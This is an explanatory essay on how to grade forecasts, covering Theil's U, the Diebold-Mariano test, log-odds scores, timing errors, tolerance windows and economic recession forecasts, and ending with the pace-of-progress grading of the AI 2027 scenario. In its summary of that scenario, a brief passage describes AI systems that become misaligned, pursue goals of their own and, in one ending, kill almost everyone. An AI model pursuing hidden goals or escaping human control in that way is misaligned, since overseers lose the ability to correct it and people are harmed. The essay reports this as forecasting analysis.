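An error of 12 points is poor if the score barely moved and good if it rose by 80. Theil's U puts the error in proportion by comparing it with that of a naive forecast, usually that nothing will change:

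U = √(sum of squared forecast errors ÷ sum of squared naive errors)

A U of 0 means the forecasts were perfect, 1 means they were no better than the naive rule, and anything above 1 means they were worse than it. On the four benchmarks, forecasting no change from the survey's starting scores would have given a typical error of 40.9 points. The respondents' typical error was 12.3 points, so U is 0.30. With the higher starting scores of 45% on Cybench and 24% on FrontierMath, U rises to 0.36.

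A forecast of no change is easy to beat, since few people expected AI to stop improving in 2025. A better test is to compare the forecasts with a rule that extends the trend, like those that beat Tetlock's experts. U also doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, as The Economics Network warns. It would still be 0.30 if all four forecasts had been too low by the same amounts.

### How far ahead economic forecasts are useful

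Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, use a similar comparison to find how far ahead forecasts remain informative. Growth and inflation tend to fluctuate around an average, so the naive forecast here is the long-run average. If a forecaster's mean squared error is at least as large as the variance of the results, a user would do as well or better by assuming the average. Breitung and Knüppel test the horizons in order, starting with the current quarter, and stop when they can no longer detect useful information.

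Researchers applied two tests to forecasts for the euro area and the G7, a group of seven large economies. They used the average predictions of professional forecasters, made up to six quarters ahead between 1996 and 2016. For quarterly growth in gross domestic product, the median limit across countries on how far ahead forecasts were informative was one and a half quarters on one test and two on the other. The limit for annual inflation was three quarters, but annual inflation is easier to forecast because it includes price changes from quarters that have already passed. Overall, forecasts of the main variables were barely informative beyond two to four quarters. The longer forecasts of US inflation made in 2016 settled at about 2.3%, almost exactly the average over the period.

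Breitung and Knüppel caution that their tests can miss weak predictive ability, particularly in small samples, and that better methods might predict further ahead. How far ahead forecasts remain informative also depends on what drives the quantity. When they included periods in which Japan made large changes to its sales tax, Japanese inflation forecasts were informative at least six quarters ahead, because governments announce such changes well in advance.

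These limits do not carry over directly to AI. Benchmark scores have climbed rather than fluctuated around an average, so even years ahead, a forecaster can easily do better than predicting the average of past scores. For quantities that drift like this, Breitung and Knüppel apply their tests to changes instead of levels. For AI, that would mean testing whether a forecaster can predict which years will bring unusually large gains. Professional economists have decades of quarterly data and can rarely do this for economic growth more than six months ahead, which is a reason to doubt precise claims about the pace of AI several years out.

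### Comparing two forecasters

The forecaster with the smaller error may only have been lucky. The Diebold-Mariano test, which two econometricians published in 1995, estimates how often luck would produce such a gap. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, gives an example in which a survey of inflation forecasts has a mean squared error of 1.80 and forecasts taken from bond prices have one of 1.92. The test has three steps:

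1. For each period, subtract one forecaster's squared error from the other's.
2. Average these differences. In the example, the average is 0.12 in favour of the survey.
3. Divide the average by its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance.

If two forecasters are equally good, the average difference between their error scores, divided by its standard error, follows the standard normal distribution in a large sample. Suppose the average difference is 0.12, and the differences in each period are independent with a standard deviation of 0.6. With 25 periods, the standard error is 0.6/√25, or 0.12, so the statistic is 1. Equally good forecasters would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, 32% of the time. With 100 periods, the same gap gives a statistic of 2, and they would produce one at least this large only 5% of the time.

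The test needs only the forecasts and results, so it works for expert judgement as well as for models. It assumes that the differences have a constant average and variance throughout the period. If they are correlated over time, the evaluator has to enlarge the standard error.

Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, but a standard test of the difference in averages showed that a gap at least that large would occur by chance 39% of the time if the groups were equally accurate. The survey therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's benchmark forecasts.

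Economists often get equally indecisive results. Profumo (2018), in *The Accuracy of the Survey of Professional Forecasters for the Euro Area*, compared forecasts from 35 rounds of a European Central Bank survey with those of three simple benchmark models. The professionals did not clearly outperform the models, and sometimes appeared to do worse. The ordinary Diebold-Mariano test is unreliable with so few rounds, so Profumo used versions designed for small samples.

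An average can also hide a forecaster who is valuable only occasionally. *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) introduces a test that compares forecasters within short, moving windows of time. In that comparison, US professional forecasters beat no-change rules and simple statistical models mainly in recessions, and were about equal to them in calmer periods. An AI forecaster might likewise be about as accurate as extrapolating the trend in most years, and more accurate only when progress suddenly speeds up. An evaluator who looked only at the average could miss this.

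### Why percentage points mislead near 0 and 100%

The benchmark errors so far have all been in percentage points, a scale on which a rise from 50% to 60% equals a rise from 89% to 99%. But the first rise cuts the number of tasks AI fails by a fifth, while the second cuts it from eleven in every hundred to one. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 88% can be too low by at most 12 points but too high by as many as 88.

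A common solution is to convert scores to log-odds. The odds are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. For SWE-bench Verified, the conversion is:

- Forecast: ln(88/12) = 1.99
- Result: ln(80.9/19.1) = 1.44
- Error: 1.44 − 1.99 = −0.55

In log-odds, the OSWorld error becomes +0.57, almost the same size as the SWE-bench error. In percentage points, it was nearly twice as large (12.6 against 7.1). Bias accounts for 17% of the mean squared error across the four benchmarks when all are measured in log-odds, compared with 28% in percentage points.

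The scale matters just as much near zero. Todd says some of his early forecasts were too low partly because he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, the first two rises are roughly equal, at 0.71 and 0.81, while the rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20.

An error measured in log-odds depends on the highest achievable score, which may be below 100%. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5 to 10% of SWE-bench Verified questions are flawed. If the highest achievable score were 90%, the forecast of 88% would have been close to the maximum, and the error would grow from −0.55 to −1.60. Log-odds are also infinite at exactly 0 or 100%. Converting the error into months avoids some of these problems, but requires a record of when AI reached each score.

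### The revenue forecast

The same respondents did much worse at forecasting revenue. They forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The result was $30.4 billion, so the forecast was too low by almost half. Many respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Only 58% of those ranges contained the actual revenue, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

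Part of the error came from the survey. It gave the starting revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The companies' total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Respondents who multiplied the starting figure by an expected growth rate would have carried this error forward. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Revenue grew about 4.8 times, so the forecast would still have been more than a quarter too low.

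Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. On Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark, but that she predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. She notes that people are usually thought to do the opposite, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating practical use, as she thinks she did in earlier years. Revenue forecasts were too low again in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

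But respondents overestimated at least one effect outside the laboratory. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. The gap was only about 1.4 percentage points, but the forecast was more than three times the actual figure, a larger proportional error than the one on revenue.

### The Metaculus tournament

An older set of forecasts shows how errors in different areas can cancel out. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

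Metaculus users assign probabilities to a range of possible values, so Prieto checked where each result fell within the forecast range. If forecasts have no bias, a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of the predicted probability. Across all the questions, Prieto found no evidence of bias.

Within individual categories, however, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators, but the evidence was weak. A planner who saw only the overall result might have trusted benchmark forecasts that were too low.

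Prieto doubts that all of these questions measured AI progress well. Some were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly ran scientific simulations. Others were about the number of papers over six months, which may depend on conference deadlines. The forecasts as a whole were only slightly better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Accuracy did not noticeably decline as the time between a question's closing and its answer increased, but few of the questions answered by then had long horizons. Most of the answered questions came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about forecasts made since.

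## Measuring how early or late a forecast was

A planner can't tell from a forecast being 62 points too low how much preparation time they would have lost by relying on it. To work that out, an evaluator has to compare the date the forecast gave for reaching a particular score with the date that score was actually reached.

### Reading one gap in two directions

Imagine a graph with dates along the bottom and scores up the side. One rising line shows the forecast and another shows the results. The size error is the vertical distance between the lines on a given date, and the timing error is the horizontal distance at a given score. They measure the same gap, and where the forecast line is straight, its slope converts one into the other:

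timing error = size error ÷ slope of the forecast line

Sometimes the evaluator can measure the timing error directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Todd reports that most forecasters expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It did so in April 2026, so their forecast date was about eight months too late.

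Other forecasts let an evaluator calculate only the minimum timing error. Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026, but it had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. His forecast was therefore at least a year too late. He predicted only one score, so the evaluator can't tell when he expected AI to reach 53% or calculate the timing error for that score.

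### A worked example from FrontierMath

Besides his FrontierMath forecast of 32% for the end of 2026, Todd predicted 97% in 2030. An evaluator can draw a line between the two, here assuming that he meant the end of 2030:

1. The line rises 65 points in four years, or 16.25 points a year.
2. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025. The line reaches 40% about half a year after the end of 2026, so the forecast was about 1.5 years too late.
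3. The actual score was 94% in September 2026. The line reaches 94% in October 2030, so the forecast was about 4 years too late.

A straight line is probably unrealistic near 100%, where the last few points tend to be the hardest to gain. An alternative is to use log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100%. The forecast then rises from −0.75 to 3.48, or 1.06 a year. It reaches 40% in spring 2027 and 94% in spring 2030, so the errors are about 1.3 and 3.6 years. It reaches 94% about half a year earlier than on the straight line because the rise from 94% to 97% takes about eight months in log-odds, compared with about two months on the straight line.

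If he meant the middle of 2030, the errors at 94% would be 3.6 years on the straight line and 3.2 years in log-odds. Todd writes that AI was "more than three years early", which fits all four estimates.

The timing error more than doubled in about nine months. If he had drawn the right curve but placed it too late, the error would have been the same at every score. His line takes 3.3 years to climb from 40% to 94%, but AI took about nine months, so he also underestimated the pace by a factor of more than four. The pace multiplier, which compares actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario, is a ratio of the same kind. Because the timing error can vary with the score, an evaluator should say which score it refers to.

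### Why flat stretches produce huge timing errors

The formula divides by the slope, so a small size error becomes a large timing error when the forecast line is nearly flat. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, gives the example of a forecast that solar cells would reach 40% efficiency by 2005, when they had reached only 36%. If efficiency then rose by one point a year, the forecast would be four years too early. If it rose by a tenth of a point a year, the same four-point error would make the forecast forty years too early.

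Small errors in the measured score also change the timing error more where the forecast line is flatter. If the line rises one point a year near the top of a benchmark, correcting the actual score by two points changes the timing error by two years. If the line levels off at 90% and the actual score is 91%, the forecast never reaches that score, so the timing error is infinite.

Where a forecast rises slowly, the size error is more informative than the timing error. An evaluator who needs a date should choose a score that the forecast passes while it is still rising quickly. Quantities that rise and fall can pass the same level several times, so a level may not identify a single date. Economists usually date these quantities by their turning points.

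### Grading forecasts of turning points

An economy reaches a peak when it stops growing and starts to shrink, and a trough when it starts to recover. An evaluator grades a series of warnings about these turns by matching each warning to a turn and recording its lead or lag, which is how long before or after the turn it came. Turns that had no warning are counted as missed, and any warning that can't be matched to a turn is a false alarm.

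A lead is different from a timing error. If someone warns in January that a recession will begin in July, and it does, the warning has a six-month lead and no timing error.

Diebold and Rudebusch (1989), in *Scoring the Leading Indicators*, evaluated the composite index of leading indicators, which combines economic statistics that tend to turn before the wider economy does. They used the index to calculate the probability that the economy would soon turn, updated that probability with each new reading, and evaluated the probabilities with formal scoring rules.

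To illustrate the updating, suppose there is a 10% probability that the index has entered the pattern that precedes a recession, and a 2% chance each month of entering it if it has not already. Before the next reading, the probability is 10% plus 2% of the remaining 90%, or 11.8%. The index then falls by an amount that is three times as likely in that pattern as in normal growth. The odds become 3 × 11.8 to 88.2, which gives a probability of 29%. Two more readings like that raise it to 56% and then 80%.

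An evaluator who counts a warning once the probability passes 50% would record one in the second month, while a 75% threshold would delay it to the third. A lower threshold gives longer lead times but more false alarms. Scoring the probabilities themselves avoids having to choose a threshold.

Turning points are rare, so a single country provides few tests. In *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, Stock and Watson focused their evaluation of recession probabilities on one sharp downturn in the autumn of 1990. A method may succeed in one downturn and fail in another.

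### How late economists recognise recessions

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, got around this problem by combining 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a year in which output fell, which gave them 153 recessions and 1,153 other years. They then checked whether the average private-sector forecast was for output to fall. The table adds H minus F, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate:

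| Date of forecast | Recessions missed | False alarms | H minus F | Average error in recessions (points of growth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 8 | 0.03 | −5.9 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 18 | 0.08 | −4.8 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 27 | 0.53 | −2.0 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 33 | 0.74 | −0.4 |

Forecasters had almost no skill at predicting recessions the year before they happened, and in October of the recession year they still missed nearly a quarter of them. In some of the false alarms, they expected output to shrink slightly, but it grew slightly.

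Forecasters revised in the right direction before recessions, but by too little. Between April and October of the year before, they lowered their growth forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but the number of missed recessions fell only from 148 to 139. They also revised too little in booms, when their forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December of the boom year.

An and colleagues could not establish why. Forecasters may lack timely data or good models, or they may fear that a wrong call will harm them more than a right one will help them. Because forecasters make similar errors in booms, An and colleagues favour the first explanation, at least to some extent.

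The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better. Its forecasts missed 147 of the recessions in April of the year before and 72 in April of the same year. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports a harsher count by an analyst named Brigden, who found that the IMF's spring forecasts predicted fewer than a quarter of that year's slumps. His count included very small economies such as Nauru. He also found that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

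Todd describes a delay like the economists' between noticing that AI progress had sped up and fully adjusting his forecasts. In early 2025 he thought it unclear whether the faster pace would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he had corrected this by the end of the year and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

### The double penalty

Ordinary error measures can treat a forecast with the wrong date as worse than one that missed the event altogether. Weather forecasters call this the double penalty. Suppose a river is at its normal level for six days except for a flood of 10 units on the fifth day. Three forecasters make these predictions:

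| Forecast | Squared errors | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A flood of 10 units on day 3 | 100 on day 3, 100 on day 5 | 200 |
| No flood | 100 on day 5 | 100 |
| 2 units above normal on days 1 to 5 | 4 on each of four days, 64 on day 5 | 80 |

The first forecaster predicted a flood of the right height but two days too early, and gets the worst score. The measure penalises that forecast twice, for predicting a flood on day 3 that did not happen and for missing the one on day 5. The third forecaster gets the best score by predicting a small rise over most of the week, although nobody could have used that forecast to prepare for a flood.

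For AI, the double penalty depends on whether the evaluator scores levels or changes. Suppose a benchmark score is 40% at the end of 2025, jumps to 70% in 2026 and stays there in 2027. One forecaster expected the jump in 2027 and another expected no jump at all:

| | Squared error on year-end scores, 2026 and 2027 | Squared error on yearly gains, 2026 and 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected the jump a year too late | 900 + 0 = 900 | 900 + 900 = 1,800 |
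| Expected no jump | 900 + 900 = 1,800 | 900 + 0 = 900 |

The forecaster who expected the jump scores better on levels but worse on gains. Scoring changes, as Breitung and Knüppel do, therefore gives no credit for predicting a year of fast progress but getting the year wrong.

### Separating a displaced forecast from a bad one

Meteorologists developed methods that measure displacement separately from other errors. *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors* (Hoffman et al., 1995) divides forecast error into three parts. Displacement error is the part that disappears when the evaluator moves the forecast to where it fits best. Amplitude error is the part that then disappears when the evaluator makes the moved forecast stronger or weaker. The remainder is residual error.

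The method needs limits on how far and how unevenly it can move the forecast. In Hoffman (1998), *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors for Model Skill Assessment and Objective Analysis*, a computer searches for the adjustment that minimises the sum of the remaining misfit, a penalty for adjustments that vary sharply from place to place, and a penalty that is negligible for small adjustments but very heavy for large ones. For the published results, the search allowed only broad, smooth adjustments, which made the two penalties unnecessary.

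One test covered an exceptionally intense storm on the US East Coast in March 1993. A forecast made 60 hours ahead put the storm's centre too far to the west-northwest and made the storm too weak, with a central pressure about 30 hectopascals too high. Across the Northern Hemisphere, Hoffman found that the adjustments accounted for 74% of the squared error in sea-level pressure 12 hours ahead and 95% five days ahead. The shares were 41% and 76% for potential vorticity, which is related to the air's rotation and has more fine detail. Du and colleagues (2000) applied the split to a set of rainfall forecasts and also found that displacement and amplitude accounted for most of the error.

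These high shares show that much of the error came from broad features in the wrong place or at the wrong strength, which forecasters can investigate separately. They do not mean that the forecasts were nearly right, because the method fitted the adjustments to the actual weather afterwards and could move different regions by different amounts.

Some hydrologists estimate a river model's timing error before they adjust the model. A model may give a flood the right shape but bring it a day early, which produces large errors where the river rises steeply. Adjusting the model to reduce those errors could spoil the shape. One way to estimate the timing error is with wavelets, which split a record into short waves so that the evaluator can measure how far one record runs ahead of another.

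Dynamic time warping is more flexible because it can stretch or compress different parts of a forecast in time, as long as events stay in the same order. It finds the match with the smallest total error. In the river example, it would stretch the two normal days before the predicted flood to cover four days and compress the days after the flood, which would reduce the error to zero.

### When realignment gives too much credit

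A forecast of the flood on day 2 would also have an error of zero under unrestricted warping, although it was three days too early. The problem is worse on a benchmark, because warping can exactly match any two curves that rise continuously from 2% to 94%, even if one takes two years and the other takes twenty. Every forecaster who predicted that AI would eventually reach 94% would get full marks, as if being "off on timing" didn't matter.

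Realignment also becomes less reliable when a predicted event could match several real ones. Hoffman notes that this is more likely for forecasts that look further ahead. A vague prediction of an "AI breakthrough" could match a different event in almost any year, so an evaluator who always picks the one closest to the predicted date will find only small timing errors.

A stricter method is to shift the whole forecast in time by a single amount. If Todd's straight line for FrontierMath is extended back to the dates of the two results, the best shift is 2.8 years earlier. This removes 82% of the mean squared error, but the line is still 21 points too high at the end of 2025 and 21 points too low in September 2026 because it rises too slowly.

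Moving the straight forecast line 2.8 years earlier has the same effect as raising it by 46 points, so the evaluator can't tell whether the forecast was late or low. An evaluator can match a forecast storm to the real one by its centre, but a steadily rising line has no such feature. To separate the two errors in an AI forecast, the evaluator needs a feature to match, such as a sudden acceleration or a specific milestone. The evaluator should also report the size of the shift next to the remaining error, so that readers don't mistake a close match after the shift for good timing.

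### Tolerance windows

Studies of past technology forecasts usually take a simpler approach and count a forecast as correct if the event happened close enough to the predicted date. Mullins allowed an error in either direction of 30% of the horizon, the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 was therefore correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. When a forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it.

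Open Philanthropy commissioned the study, which covered forecasts at least ten years ahead in 16 documents, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s. The analysts could check 435 forecasts, and about 35% succeeded. The results for the five main methods were:

| Method | Success rate | Average size of timing error (years) | Average timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 48% | 5.4 | 0.6 too early |
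| Trends described in words | 41% | 7.3 | 0.4 too late |
| Models | 38% | 5.0 | 1.4 too late |
| Scenarios and games | 30% | 6.7 | 0.8 too late |
| Expert opinion | 16% | 10.1 | 6.3 too late |

In the last column, errors in opposite directions cancel out. Mullins concluded that long-range forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late. But the timing errors cover only the forecasts whose events had happened, which were 236 of the 423 in the main analysis. Many of the other 187 were presumably too early. The analysis also left out twelve forecasts that missed by more than 23 years, a rule that would have excluded Simon and Newell's chess prediction.

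The comparison between methods is also weak. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by Gordon and Helmer, so their poor record may reflect that report more than experts in general. Some of its predictions were too vague to date easily. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes its prediction of a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If this means something like the internet, its arrival date depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another prediction was that the military would have a lightweight rocket weapon for individual soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

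An earlier study from the same research programme had found experts more useful. The study's analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). In the resulting article, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

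In the 2018 results, only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in the main analysis had come true at any date, compared with 52 of the 78 forecasts based on numerical trends. This is evidence against trusting experts on direction while discounting their dates, an approach the finding above would support. Neither study settles the question, because so many of the expert forecasts came from one report.

### How the window changes the verdict

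A wider window makes a forecast more likely to succeed by luck. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, assuming horizons spread evenly from 1 to 36 years and events spread evenly over 59 years. But the study included only horizons of ten years or more, which have wider windows. Starting the range at ten years would raise the estimate to about a quarter.

The report says all the methods beat random guessing, but its test could only detect methods that did worse. Expert opinion scored 17% in the main analysis, below the random-guess baseline of 21%, though not by enough to rule out bad luck. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, does not find that baseline convincing.

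Mullins also tried windows from 0 to 100% of the horizon. The comparisons with random guessing were fairly stable until the window became about 20 percentage points wider or narrower. Forecasts based on trends described in words gained little from a moderately wider window, because they tended to be off by either less than a year or about twice the horizon.

A book's reputation can also change when both the scoring rule and the sample of forecasts change. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of them good and timely. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the same book and found that 12 (37.5%) succeeded. Because the two samples differ, stricter date requirements explain only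 part of any gap.

A window proportional to the horizon also allows more years of error on longer forecasts. In the 2018 study, the window was three years either side for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one. Success rates were almost the same for horizons of ten years (34%), 11 to 20 years (33%) and more than 20 years (36%), but this does not mean that the longest forecasts came as close to the date as the shorter ones.

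Such windows also favour forecasts that are too late. An event cannot arrive before someone predicts it, so a forecast that is too late can never miss by more than 100% of its horizon, while one that is too early can miss by any amount. Three forecasts show the effect, using the straight-line estimate for FrontierMath:

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Error as a share of the horizon | Actual wait ÷ expected wait |
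|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: computer chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 300% | 4 |
| Todd: 94% on FrontierMath | 5.2 years | 1.1 years | 79% | about 1/5 |
| Surveyed researchers: unsolved mathematical problem | about 30 years | under 2 years | about 94% | about 1/17 |

All three forecasts fail with a 30% window. The FrontierMath forecast passes at 80%, the researchers' median passes at 100% despite being about 28 years too late, and Simon and Newell's chess prediction passes only at 300%. By the ratio in the last column, however, the researchers made the largest error, because they expected 17 times the actual wait, while Simon and Newell expected a quarter of the actual wait.

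An evaluator can remove this asymmetry by setting the tolerance as a ratio, such as half to twice the expected wait. A ten-year forecast would then pass if the event happened five to twenty years after the forecast was made. All three forecasts in the table would still fail.

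## The AI 2027 scenario and its pace of progress

An evaluator can also use a ratio of waiting times to grade a whole scenario. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has done this since February 2026 for *AI 2027*, the scenario its members published in April 2025. It first found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's speed. By November, the group estimated that one central quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research, was five months ahead of the scenario.

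### What the authors predicted

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Through 2025 and 2026, its AI systems get better at coding and begin to speed up AI research. In early 2027 they come close to automating all of the company's coding, and China steals the leading model. Over the rest of the year, AI systems build better successors, which speed up progress further, until AI is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. AI 2027 calls this period the takeoff.

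Staff then find signs that the systems are misaligned and have goals of their own. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down, and the scenario has an ending for each result. In the ending its authors considered more likely, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and, with some luck, keeps control.

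In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said that the team gave its best guess on the main points, such as timing, and then filled in details it knew to be unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems develop. Counting correct details would therefore be a poor way to test the scenario.

The scenario uses the team's modal year, 2027, although their medians were later. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. He suggested treating the story as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like".

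### How the pace multiplier works

The pace multiplier is 1 if a quantity keeps up with the scenario, and 0.5 if it moves half as fast. The value of the leading AI company shows how to calculate it:

1. Find the level that the quantity has reached. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, up from $300 billion when the scenario came out.
2. Find when the scenario reached that level, which was June 2025.
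3. Measure both waits from publication. The scenario took two to three months, and OpenAI took about six.
4. Divide the scenario's wait by the actual wait. The pace was between a third and a half.

The AI Futures Project averages the results for different quantities and uses the average to rescale the scenario's later dates:

new date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date) ÷ pace

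In decimal years, the publication date is 2025.25, and the takeoff runs from 2027.0 to 2028.0. A pace of 0.65 gives:

- Start: 2025.25 + 1.75 ÷ 0.65 = 2027.94, or December 2027
- End: 2025.25 + 2.75 ÷ 0.65 = 2029.48, or June 2029

This agrees with the project's own range of late 2027 to mid-2029. The takeoff now lasts about 18 months instead of 12. The project also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

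The formula assumes that delays grow in proportion to time. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review from that autumn, found that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September, and described progress as about one month behind. If the delay stays at one month, events that the scenario puts in January 2027 will happen in February. If the delay instead grows in proportion to time, the same events will be about four months late, because the scenario's first five months took six months in reality, a pace of 0.83.

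### The February 2026 grading

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group reported these results:

| Quantity | Scenario | Actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 72% rising to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Well behind |
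| Length of coding tasks AI can do | Two versions of the forecast | | Pace of 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Speed-up of AI software research from using AI | Already substantial in early 2025 | Late 2025 similar to the scenario's starting value | Far behind |
| Computing power | Several forecasts | | Mostly on pace |

The largest training run was the possible exception on computing power. The project was very uncertain, but its best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

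The coding-task result, which uses METR's 80% reliability measure, has two values because the graph that the project originally shared in 2025 showed the wrong curve. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as on the correct curve from the project's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the published one. The figure to use for testing the model is 1.04, while 0.66 is fairer for grading what the group told its readers in April 2025.

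For the speed-up of research, which the AI Futures Project calls "uplift", the error was mainly in the starting level, but the multiplier makes it look like slow progress. After the project published the scenario, METR released a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. The project then lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025. In a reply to a reader, it wrote that uplift had risen significantly during 2025 and that the low grade was "arguably" unfair.

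### How the weights change the answer

The headline figure of 65% depends on how the project combined the results. It grouped related predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which mostly kept pace with the scenario. The median of 15 results is the eighth when they are ranked, so seven similar results largely determine it. The project preferred categories because it was less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI could do with it.

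The rescaling formula shows how much the choice matters:

| Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | End of July 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The same 15 predictions can therefore support a takeoff starting in spring 2027 or spring 2028. The project published both sets of averages and chose the set less favorable to its scenario. Someone who thinks computing power is the main driver of AI progress could reasonably choose 84%.

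A pace of 65% was also close to what Kokotajlo expected. If his median of 2028 means the middle of that year and the scenario's takeoff is centred on mid-2027, he expected a pace of about 70% (2.25 ÷ 3.25). Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was 2031. That implies a pace of about 40%, so progress in 2025 was faster than he had expected.

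### Predictions without numbers

The project judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. As the scenario described, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, but few people used them. Coding agents did much better. The race between companies was closer than in the scenario, where OpenBrain leads by three to nine months. The project estimated the actual lead at two months or less.

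Some of these predictions were easy. *AI 2027* acknowledges that its description of how companies train models to follow a written list of principles was already true in April 2025. Other predictions are hard to check. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model was aligned until something goes wrong.

Outside reviewers have noticed that parts of the scenario seem to be unfolding at different speeds. *AI 2027 Tracker*, which covers 53 predictions, describes a "risks before capabilities" pattern. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps a dangerous model internal in January 2027. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, to about 40 organisations.

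Giving 40 organisations access to a model is not the same as keeping it internal. If this still counts as a match for the scenario's prediction, it came nine months early, while valuations and benchmark results were behind the predicted schedule. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff produced their own version of the timelines forecast, concedes that it cannot measure how accurate a story is.

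### The August update

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% and used 75% as their working figure. They had predicted that the leading company would have $55 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were together at $100 billion by July, so at least one of them was already at $50 billion or more.

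Part of the increase may have come from a change in the predictions graded. The AI Futures Project dropped its old forecasts for benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. Removing SWE-bench would raise the average, while removing computing forecasts that were mostly on pace could lower it. An outsider can't tell how much AI progress had sped up without a grade for the same predictions on both dates.

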